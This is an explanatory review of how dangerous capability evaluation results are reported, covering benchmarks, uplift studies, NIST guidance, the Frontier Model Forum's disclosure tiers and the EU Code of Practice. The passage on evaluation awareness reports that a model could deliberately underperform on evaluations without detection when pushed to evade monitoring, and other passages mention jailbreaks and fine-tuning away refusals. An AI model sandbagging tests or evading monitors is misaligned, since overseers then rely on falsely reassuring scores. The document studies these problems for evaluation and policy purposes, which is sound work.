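# Reporting standards and checklists for dangerous capability evaluation results, 2024 to 2026

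## Dangerous capability tests and the reports that publish them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer network or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish some of the results in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which describes the model's testing and risks. Leading developers have committed to such tests in their own safety policies, in voluntary promises to the White House and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that there was no widely used standard for reporting results and that many model reports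 omitted basic details of method.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies

Developers test for dangerous capabilities mainly through automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Most automated assessments are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test with images that the biosecurity group SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 0.59 on this test, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same one on every new model and compare the results. Their weakness is that a score measures what the model can answer, not whether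 an attacker could use the answers to cause harm.

In a red-teaming exercise, people play the attacker and try to draw harmful help out of the model, following up whatever looks promising. This can turn up dangers that no question-writer thought of. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red teaming as proof that a dangerous output exists, but argue that it cannot establish whether the model makes non-experts in general more capable. One reason, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), is that the exercises tend to stop once harmful text appears, and red-team reports rarely compare that text with what a motivated person could find by ordinary web search, so a model that repeats a public textbook can look alarming.

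An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what people can do with public tools, by setting the same task to people with and without the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone, without protocols, on laboratory tasks that together model the building of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62,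 so the true effect could be nil or much larger than estimated.

The study matters for interpreting benchmark scores because the models it tested beat experts on biology benchmarks. In the task that required choosing DNA fragments, the models often produced wrong sequences, and participants who used them ordered the correct materials no more often than the others did. However, the result is weak evidence about newer models, and so few participants finished that the study could have missed a modest effect.

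Gupta and colleagues found a similar split with a different method. Their non-expert participants wrote attack plans, and specialists graded them without knowing who had used the model. The specialists rated the instruction in some model-assisted plans on a par with an expert's, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

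Red teaming and uplift studies can overlap. The research organisation RAND turned a red-teaming exercise into a small uplift study by splitting 15 cells between internet access alone and internet access plus a language model. It found no significant difference in the viability of the cells' plans, using models from summer 2023. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and developers skip them when they expect no surprises. Anthropic ran neither uplift trials nor expert red teaming on the chemical and biological abilities of Claude Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not push the frontier beyond its stronger Claude Mythos 5. Published reports rely heavily on benchmarks, and most reporting rules since 2024 address benchmarks first.

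### What a model report is for

Model reports developed from the much shorter model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the model card as a one- or two-page record of a model's purpose, recommended uses and test results. By comparison, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. The original template had a place for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

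The developer writes the report, usually for the day the model is released, and may include findings from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. Government institutes also publish their own evaluation results. Developers can revise a report after publication. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log. One entry, from nearly three weeks after release, corrects scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration.

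Readers include regulators, businesses deciding whether to use the model, rival developers and independent researchers. Researchers value the reports because they open the method to inspection, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as helping both public trust and the still-young science of evaluation. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, since the questions, the tools or the version of the model may be private, so they often have only the developer's account to rely on.

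Developers are the first to act on the results. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its risk policy. It encrypted the model's files, monitored all tool-using work and restricted the model's use inside the company before giving more staff access. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model. Governments can use the same results to prepare defences. The stakes are highest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it cannot take them back.

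Benchmark scores alone do not settle such decisions. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests and did slightly better on some. Anthropic nonetheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model for novel weapons, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had to run a protein-design project alone for 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One of two Opus 5 runs produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none.

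### An invented entry and its gaps

The following entry is invented, and no developer published it:

> The model scored 62% on a 50-question virology troubleshooting test and does not reach our high-risk threshold.

It reads like a result. It leaves at least seven things unknown, most of which have a term of art attached.

- Which version the testers used. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and an early snapshot may be weaker than the model on sale.
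- Whether safeguards were on. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, for example training it to refuse questions about pathogens, or a filter that blocks the answers. Suppose the model refused ten of the 50 questions and the testers marked each refusal as wrong. It then got 31 right out of the 40 it attempted, or 78%. The effect can also run the other way: McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.
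- How hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, tuning and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. One attempt per question with no tools is weak elicitation; five attempts with a literature search, keeping the best answer, is stronger. Some of these techniques can each raise scores as much as a switch to a significantly larger model.
- How the testers marked the answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%. Written answers need a marker, who may be a human expert or an autograder, which is a model that marks another model's answers, for instance by checking each one against an expert's key. Researchers have caught autograders favouring answers from their own model family.
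- How experts score. A baseline is a comparison score, usually from human experts or novices on the same test. If experts averaged 22%, as they did on the Virology Capabilities Test, 62% would be nearly three times the expert level. If experts averaged 90%, the same 62% would suggest a mediocre student.
- How uncertain the number is. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, works through a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the range to expect if testers repeated the exercise with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for 31 right answers out of 50 gives roughly 48% to 74%.
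- What score would have changed the verdict. A rule-out threshold is a score below which a test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer might decide beforehand that anything under 60%, the average of science undergraduates, rules out expert-level troubleshooting. Under that rule 62% rules out nothing and calls for more testing. If the line stood at 65% instead, two more right answers would have crossed it.

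The last gap is probably the worst, because a developer that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pick one that the model does not reach.

Even when all seven gaps are closed, two more terms are needed to interpret the score. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which ability of the AI model would help them. For example, a small group with undergraduate science training and about $15,000 might try to make a known pathogen and get stuck in the laboratory. Help with virology troubleshooting would directly address that group's problem, but would matter much less to a state programme that already employs virologists. The invented entry's verdict about "high risk" isn't linked to either group.

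Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. For example, a model might notice that a question is stilted like an exam question and answer more cautiously than it would answer a customer. OpenAI listed evaluation awareness as one limitation of its tests of how well GPT-6 Astra follows its instructions. OpenAI also found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Such underperformance on a dangerous capability test would produce a falsely reassuring score.

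### Two reasons to withhold detail

Developers have good reason to withhold some test details that readers may want, because publishing true information can create risks, known as information hazards. A weapons benchmark may contain hundreds of questions with correct answers, which anyone who downloads it could study. Publishing the methods testers used to get around a model's safeguards is also risky, and ISED warns that a full account would amount to a playbook for attacking that model.

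When a test can't be published in full, evaluators usually publish a redacted sample and show the rest to a trusted independent party. That party can then provide an attestation, which is a statement that it has seen or checked the unpublished material. For example, a government institute might confirm in the model report that it read the full question set and found it relevant to the stated threat.

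Contamination is a separate problem that affects harmless tests too. Once test questions are online, they may enter the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Some test-makers plant a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps detect whether a model has trained on the test. ISED doubts that such methods are enough and proposes holding back a large share of the questions, because developers could also use the published ones to generate similar training material. Anthropic says it has high confidence that good scores on two of its biology tests reflect skill, because the sequences are unpublished.

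Neither reason does much to excuse the invented entry. Expert scores, the number of test runs and the threshold are of little use to an attacker, and publishing them causes no contamination. The conflict is real for test questions and for elicitation, where a detailed account of how testers defeated the safeguards could help someone else do the same.

### A good test and a good report

Test quality and reporting quality are separate but easy to confuse. A good test measures the ability that matters, with enough questions, sound scoring and serious elicitation, and a good report lets an outsider tell whether the test had those qualities. A developer could report a poor test well by describing it in full, for example as 20 multiple-choice questions with one attempt each and no expert comparison. If another developer ran a careful uplift trial but published only one sentence about it, outsiders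 would have no grounds to trust the finding.

McCaslin and colleagues grade only whether a report contains the information a reviewer needs. They accept that a report could meet their criteria even if the testing behind it was highly flawed, and they warn against using their grades to judge whether a model is safe. This information is still useful, because a reader who can see that a test was weak can judge its result much better than one who is given only the conclusion.

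Advocates of reporting standards cite the CONSORT guidelines, which set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial. They also cite the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, which the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 and which asks authors to describe their models, data, code and experiments clearly.

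## First proposals, 2024 to spring 2025

Developers promised to publish the results of dangerous capability tests before anyone had set out what a published result should contain. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the US White House, and eight more joined them that September. They agreed to test their models before release and to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, as far as they could do so responsibly. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework naming the level of risk they would not accept. They also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, unless openness would increase the risk or expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

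Neither set of commitments defined the minimum a report had to contain. A company could omit the number of questions, the expert comparison and the model version and still comply, and it decided for itself what was too sensitive to publish. According to Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Meta, which had made both sets of commitments, published only one sentence about CBRN testing of its Llama 3.1 model, to the effect that it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

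### NIST AI 800-1

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the US government's first attempt at fuller guidance with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Dual-use models can be used for harmful as well as useful ends. The guidance was voluntary and covered a model's whole life cycle. It advised developers to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, weigh the results before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

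The institute suggested records for developers to keep so that they could later show what they had done. It also asked them to publish an account of how they assessed and managed misuse risk, but to leave out details that could help an attacker.

The draft was most useful for connecting tests to threats, and McCaslin and colleagues later cited it for the point that readers need the threat model to interpret a score. It was less useful for writing up results because it dealt with managing risk and did not list what to report about each test, so a developer could follow it closely and still publish only a percentage. It remained a draft throughout this period, and McCaslin and colleagues were still citing the second draft in August 2025. NIST covered benchmark testing in a separate 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2.

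### Righetti's questions for CBRN test results

Luca Righetti offered a more practical tool in a blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). He reviewed the evidence in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which accompanied the release of o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering.

OpenAI had raised its CBRN risk rating from low to medium because o1-preview was significantly better than Google search at helping trained experts plan an attack. It did not rate the model "high", the level at which a model gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training. OpenAI's policy barred it from releasing a high-risk model until safeguards had lowered the risk. The company argued that making a CBRN weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that its models could not replace. It was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory to examine this, but it released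 o1-preview before the study was complete and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether the model clearly fails it. A test supports the claim that a model can't help novices only if both answers are yes. A model that fails a very hard test may still manage the easier real task, and passing an easy test doesn't show whether the model can help a novice.

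| Test | What it covers | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Spotting errors and omissions in laboratory protocols | 74.5% (near-final version), 81% (final) | About 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon Scientific's tacit knowledge test | Practical know-how that published papers leave out | 69.1% (near-final version) | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios | Predicting the outcome of multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialist software |

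ProtocolQA comes closest to a good rule-out test, since picking the right answer about a faulty protocol is easier than getting an experiment to work. But the model scored about as well as the experts. OpenAI did not publish the expert score, so Righetti got it from the benchmark's developers.

The Gryphon result is harder to interpret because OpenAI gave neither an expert score nor an example question. A score of 69.1% could be a failure or could match specialists' performance. Righetti notes that experts may score well below 100% on such tests because the questions often contain mistakes. In one popular benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

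The model did clearly worse than experts on Cloning Scenarios, but a model could do badly on this test and still be good at coaching someone through laboratory work. The research organisation FutureHouse built the test to see whether models could assist professional biologists, and each question typically takes an expert 10 to 60 minutes. Some CBRN weapons involve no cloning.

Righetti also raised several points of detail, any of which could change the verdict:

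- Most of the scores came from a version of the model that was still in training. The final version gained 6.5 points on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI gave no final score for the Gryphon test.
- The experts had tools that the model may have lacked, such as internet search on ProtocolQA and DNA software on Cloning Scenarios.
- A novice working with a model may do much better than the model alone. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. On its own, GPT-4o may have scored close to zero, although OpenAI could have changed the questions between the two reports.
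- An average can hide a dangerous peak. A model that scores in the 60s overall might score 90% on questions about one virus and 40% on another.
- Users find better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release. Anthropic had put a 30% chance on its Claude 3 model triggering at least one of its hard CBRN tests within three months, while OpenAI published no forecast of this kind.

He also noticed that four of the five scores OpenAI reported for Cloning Scenarios were exactly 39.4%, which seemed unlikely on a test of 41 questions. That score also doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 41, since 16 would give 39.0% and 17 would give 41.5%. It does match 13 out of 33. OpenAI may have run only part of the test or averaged several runs, but readers have to guess because it didn't state the number of questions and runs.

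The most damaging of these objections concerns the missing expert score on ProtocolQA, which OpenAI could have given in half a sentence and which undercuts the company's conclusion. The objection about tools looks weaker, at least for cloning, because the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview access to DNA software in a pilot study and found no clear effect on its cloning score. Righetti disclosed that his employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three benchmarks.

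In a comment under the post, BioLP-bench's creator raised a problem that better reporting would not solve. The commenter pointed out that GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but very different scores on BioLP-bench, 17% and 7.1%. Both benchmarks test laboratory troubleshooting and supposedly measure similar abilities, and the commenter knew of no explanation for the discrepancy.

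In an earlier post, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti explained why results like these are rarely conclusive. A model that fails a test is probably safe, but observers can still dispute whether one that passes is dangerous. His two questions are therefore more useful for checking reassuring claims than for deciding how alarmed to be about a high score. He and McCaslin's team later expanded his approach into the STREAM checklist.

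Righetti also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to check its work, and noted that other companies published much less. A developer that discloses almost nothing about its method avoids this sort of criticism, which is one argument for holding every developer to the same checklist.

### Testing with safeguards on and off

Bowen and colleagues focused on one question, whether a model scores low because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. They asked companies to report two sets of results. A pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, and estimates what an attacker could get out of it without restrictions. A post-mitigation test uses the model with its safeguards in place, as customers would use it.

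The first matters even for a well-protected model because attackers can get around the protection. They can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. They can undo its safety training through a company's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. They can also steal the model's files. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the files and train the refusals away.

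Bowen and colleagues set out the four possible combinations of results and what each would mean for release:

- The model lacks dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests. It is probably safe to offer as a service or as an open-weight release, though no test draws out everything a model can do.
- The model lacks dangerous capabilities but complies with dangerous requests. It may still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model.
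- The model has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably. The developer may be able to offer it as a restricted service, but should not release the weights and needs strong protection against theft.
- The model has dangerous capabilities and complies. The developer should not release it in any form until it has stronger safeguards.

One set of results is not enough to tell the cases in the list apart. If a developer tests only with safeguards on, it cannot tell the first case from the third, which call for opposite decisions about releasing the weights. Testing only with safeguards off does not separate the third case from the fourth, so the developer does not know whether even a restricted service is safe.

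Few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. It said the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not say how often. At the time, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on unrestricted data. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining the term, and did not report results with safeguards on. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests in those tests. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

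OpenAI came out best, for its report on the full o1 model, which compared the versions with and without safeguards on CBRN tasks and gave specific scores. This improved on its September 2024 figures for o1-preview, which came from a model with safeguards. But *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of its research, points out that OpenAI then launched its Deep Research tool with a "medium" risk rating and a promise to publish the evaluations later.

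Usually, only a developer's own staff could test a model with its safeguards off. Bowen and colleagues found that METR, a non-profit that tests models, and the UK AI Safety Institute worked mainly with the versions that companies offered to the public. They suggest that these evaluators may have had little access to anything else.

The proposed remedy is sound, but its definition of an unrestricted model is hard to satisfy. Bowen and colleagues expect the unrestricted version to be at least as capable as the restricted one on harmless subjects. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without safeguards, and the developer then has to build one. That version may be weaker than the restricted one, as it was for o1 on two tests, so a pre-mitigation score is not necessarily the worst case.

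Bowen and colleagues proposed compulsory disclosure of both sets of capabilities to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public reports because they did not want every detail published. They also showed that a law would not necessarily lead to this disclosure unless its text explicitly required it. For example, SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did not explicitly require tests of both versions.

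### Reports, audit cards and checklists

In 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Transparency Report, which tried to list everything a good report should contain. As McCaslin and colleagues describe it, a developer would publish its results along with its evaluation methods, including prompts, fine-tuning strategies and code. It would also publish outside testers' findings next to its own so that readers could compare them, which neither set of voluntary commitments required. But the proposal covered evaluation in general, and much of what developers would have to publish, such as the exact prompts and tuning, is what they are most reluctant to release for weapons tests.

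Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, turned to the circumstances of a test. An audit, as they use the word, is a formal evaluation of a model, and an audit card records how it came about. It can be a separate document or a section of a model report. They drew up the template from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six headings:

- who the testers were, including their expertise and track record
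- what they tested and for what purpose, and when the result will go out of date
- how they ran the test, and how the ability it measures relates to the danger
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how the developer chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Across all six, testers should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their evidence. The entry on expiry is unusual because it sets out in advance what would invalidate a result. If a developer tested a model in March and substantially fine-tuned it in June, the March audit card would already list substantial fine-tuning as a change that invalidates the result.

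Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against the template, giving 0 for no information under a heading, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for the scope of the evaluation (1.25) and its procedure (1.15), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and the selection and payment of testers (0.15). Only three reports included anything about selection or payment, and each scored 1. Twelve gave some detail about the testers' expertise, but only three described their background.

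The marks measure thoroughness alone, so a report could score 2 for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. The sample also mixes developers' reports with those of outside evaluators, and covers more than dangerous capabilities. A developer's marks also depended on which document was scored. Four Google documents had average marks ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, and Meta's long paper on Llama 3 got full marks for procedure while its shorter model card got 1. Meta's public record was therefore somewhat better than its one sentence on CBRN tests suggests, though the mark for procedure is not specific to those tests.

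Still, a report can describe a test's procedure fully and leave out circumstances that matter greatly for a safety claim. An outside tester might describe its method perfectly without mentioning that it had three days, no access to the unrestricted model and a contract from the developer. A reader who knew those facts would interpret its reassuring result quite differently. Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including regulations and companies' own policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an audit.

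In May 2025, RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, a checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). It mainly covers how to run a capability evaluation well, but McCaslin and colleagues identify several items that bear on reporting. Under these items, testers should record before the test how they will analyse the results (preregistration), specify their prompting techniques and computing budget, and give baseline scores for comparison.

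Preregistration was the most valuable of these for dangerous capability tests because it guards against choosing thresholds after seeing the results. The computing budget matters because nobody can compare two developers' scores without it. McCaslin and colleagues concluded that none of these proposals covered the whole evaluation process in a form developers could easily apply to a model report.

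### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Earlier proposals came from researchers and government, and mostly asked for more disclosure. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers, set out what it thought developers should keep back. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three groups. The first is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, meaning government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. The third is private, for the developer and, where they need the information to act, bodies such as evaluators or national security agencies.

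| Item | Default tier | Marked as depending on the result? | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | No | State what the evaluation investigates |
| Scientific domain | Public | No | Name the field, and the sub-field in general terms |
| High-level methods | Public | No | Give the type of test and one example question, with hazardous details removed |
| Methods for public benchmarks | Public | No | Report in full |
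| Participant profile | Public | No | Describe participants' biology expertise and AI experience |
| Models tested | Public | Yes | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| Task examples | Public | Yes | Publish harmless examples only |
| Analysis methodology | Public | Yes | Explain the calculations, without details that reveal misuse-relevant abilities |
| Key high-level findings | Public | Yes | Give scores, human baselines and risk levels with and without safeguards |
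| Results on public benchmarks | Public | No | Report in full |
| Study limitations | Public | No | Admit weak statistics, bias and doubts about generalising |
| Fully specified threat models | Trusted networks | Yes | Keep mostly private for the most severe threats |
| In-depth methods | Trusted networks | No | Share sensitive designs and bespoke tests |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation | Trusted networks | Yes | Release some of it publicly in outline |
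| High-level model enhancements | Trusted networks | Yes | Share how testers improved the model's performance, such as by fine-tuning |
| Specific model vulnerabilities | Private | Yes | Share more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months |
| Training data | Private | No | Withhold data that made the model better at a biology test |
| Private datasets | Private | No | Share with developers, evaluators or security bodies that need them |

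Eight of the 18 items can change tier, because the same fact may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the testers found. The name of a model that did poorly on every test is of no use to an attacker, but if the model gave accurate weapons advice and had weak safeguards, an attacker who knew its name would know which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold the name in that case, unless the model was already public, in which case naming it would also help security experts fix the problem. The Forum would also hold back an analysis that exposes an exploitable weakness until the developer has repaired it. Footnotes allow some flexibility on two further items, the scientific sub-field and the participants' profile.

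Some of the experts the Forum consulted thought that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim is meant to reassure the public, so outsiders need enough detail to check it. Disclosure is also less risky, because a test the model failed gives an attacker little to work with. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level.

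This reasoning holds up well for biology. Parts of the public tier were also more demanding than what companies were publishing. The tier would have required OpenAI to give an expert score for ProtocolQA and a redacted example question from the Gryphon test, which would have answered two of Righetti's complaints. The Forum also wanted risk levels with and without safeguards.

But the companies deciding what to make public were deciding about their own results, and this shows in a few places, including the treatment of elicitation, which the Forum calls model enhancement. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but it put those methods in the trusted tier because there was not enough consensus to make them public. Any disagreement among the experts therefore favoured secrecy. Without some account of elicitation, a reader can't tell whether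 a model scored low because it was weak or because the testers made little effort. The Forum does suggest publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as whether the model had tools, which would partly close this gap at very little risk.

The Forum gives commercial as well as security reasons for withholding details. It cites proprietary concerns for keeping training data private, and it puts bespoke benchmarks in the trusted tier partly because they are proprietary. A reader who finds a detail missing cannot tell which reason applied.

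The larger difficulty is that each developer runs its own tests, decides whether the results are hazardous and chooses how much to publish, and the Forum doesn't ask anyone independent to confirm the choice. A thin report could mean that the model is dangerous, or that the testing was poor and the developer doesn't want to show it. Even developers that followed the rules honestly would produce a public record that is detailed about reassuring results and sparse about alarming ones.

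*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that developers share hazardous tests privately with other labs, governments and outside evaluators, and publish a small, partly random selection of the questions with transcripts of the model's answers. The random selection would make it harder for a developer to show only the easiest or least worrying examples.

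## The EU Code of Practice, July 2025

The Frontier Model Forum left each developer to decide who should see the sensitive parts of its test results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, removes most of that choice with respect to the regulator. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it promise to give the European Commission a nearly unredacted account of their testing when they release a model, but they have to disclose much less to the public.

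### A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

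The Code offers companies a way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which covers dangerous capability tests, applies only to the few that provide models with systemic risk.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, must show by other means that it meets them. The chapter also states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

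The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not show which chapters the others signed. The safety chapter is optional for companies without a systemic-risk model, so some of the smaller firms may not have signed it. It would have little practical effect on those that did.

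According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta was the most notable company to have declined to sign as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Bowen and colleagues had found serious gaps in the safety reporting of both Meta and DeepSeek, so some of the developers whose reports most needed improving are not signatories. But any of them that provides a systemic-risk model in the EU is still subject to the Act.

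### The Model Report, measure by measure

The main reporting duty is in Commitment 7, which requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The report overlaps with developers' public system cards but is a separate document with its own required contents. A developer could send the Office a link to its system card if the card contained everything required. One Model Report may cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail.

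Under Measure 7.1, the developer gives a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, training and abilities, explains how people use it or are likely to use it, and describes each version on the market, including differences in safeguards. The developer also sets out how the model should behave: the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority, what it should refuse, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

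Measure 7.2 requires a developer that decides to release a model to give a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it reached the decision, including any part that outside evaluators played. The list of conditions resembles the expiry entry that Staufer and colleagues proposed for audit cards, but it applies to the whole case for release. For example, a developer might write that its case assumes nobody can fine-tune the model.

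The justification relies on criteria in a separate document, the developer's Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four listed risks, the Framework must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for errors such as weak elicitation. The tiers and margin are the Code's nearest equivalent to a rule-out threshold, but a developer could still change them after seeing its results. It must finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before release. It might have some test results by then, and it can update the Framework afterwards. Each update needs a dated entry explaining the change, so the AI Office could at least see that a threshold had changed.

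Measure 7.3 contains most of what a reader needs to interpret a test. The developer must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe:

- how it ran the evaluations, and what tests and tasks they contained
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", between versions of the model and between test settings

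It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", which is close to the paired results that Bowen and colleagues wanted. If these rules had applied to o1-preview, OpenAI would have had to explain how the scores of the near-final and final versions compared. It would also have struggled to omit the expert score on ProtocolQA, which already existed.

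The developer also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the Office can see, for example, whether the model refused, misread the question or came close to a dangerous answer. If a model gave a worrying answer in one run out of ten, five random samples would include no such answer about 59% of the time. To compensate, the Code requires the developer to add any record that "materially" affects the understanding of a risk, and to send a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if the Office asks. However, the developer draws the samples itself, and nobody else checks that the draw was random.

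The same measure covers the access and resources that testers had, which was one of the weakest areas in the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. Outside evaluators may send this information directly to the AI Office, so they can report too little testing time themselves. The developer also describes its safeguards and their limits, its protection against theft, and its plans for the model over the next six months.

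Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. Those evaluators and reviewers keep control over publication of their findings. The developer also explains why it chose its outside evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption applied.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that matter beyond one model, such as a much more efficient architecture, or reasoning that humans find harder to follow. The deadlines are in Measures 7.6 and 7.7:

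| What happens | What the developer owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new model goes on the market | Model Report | By release |
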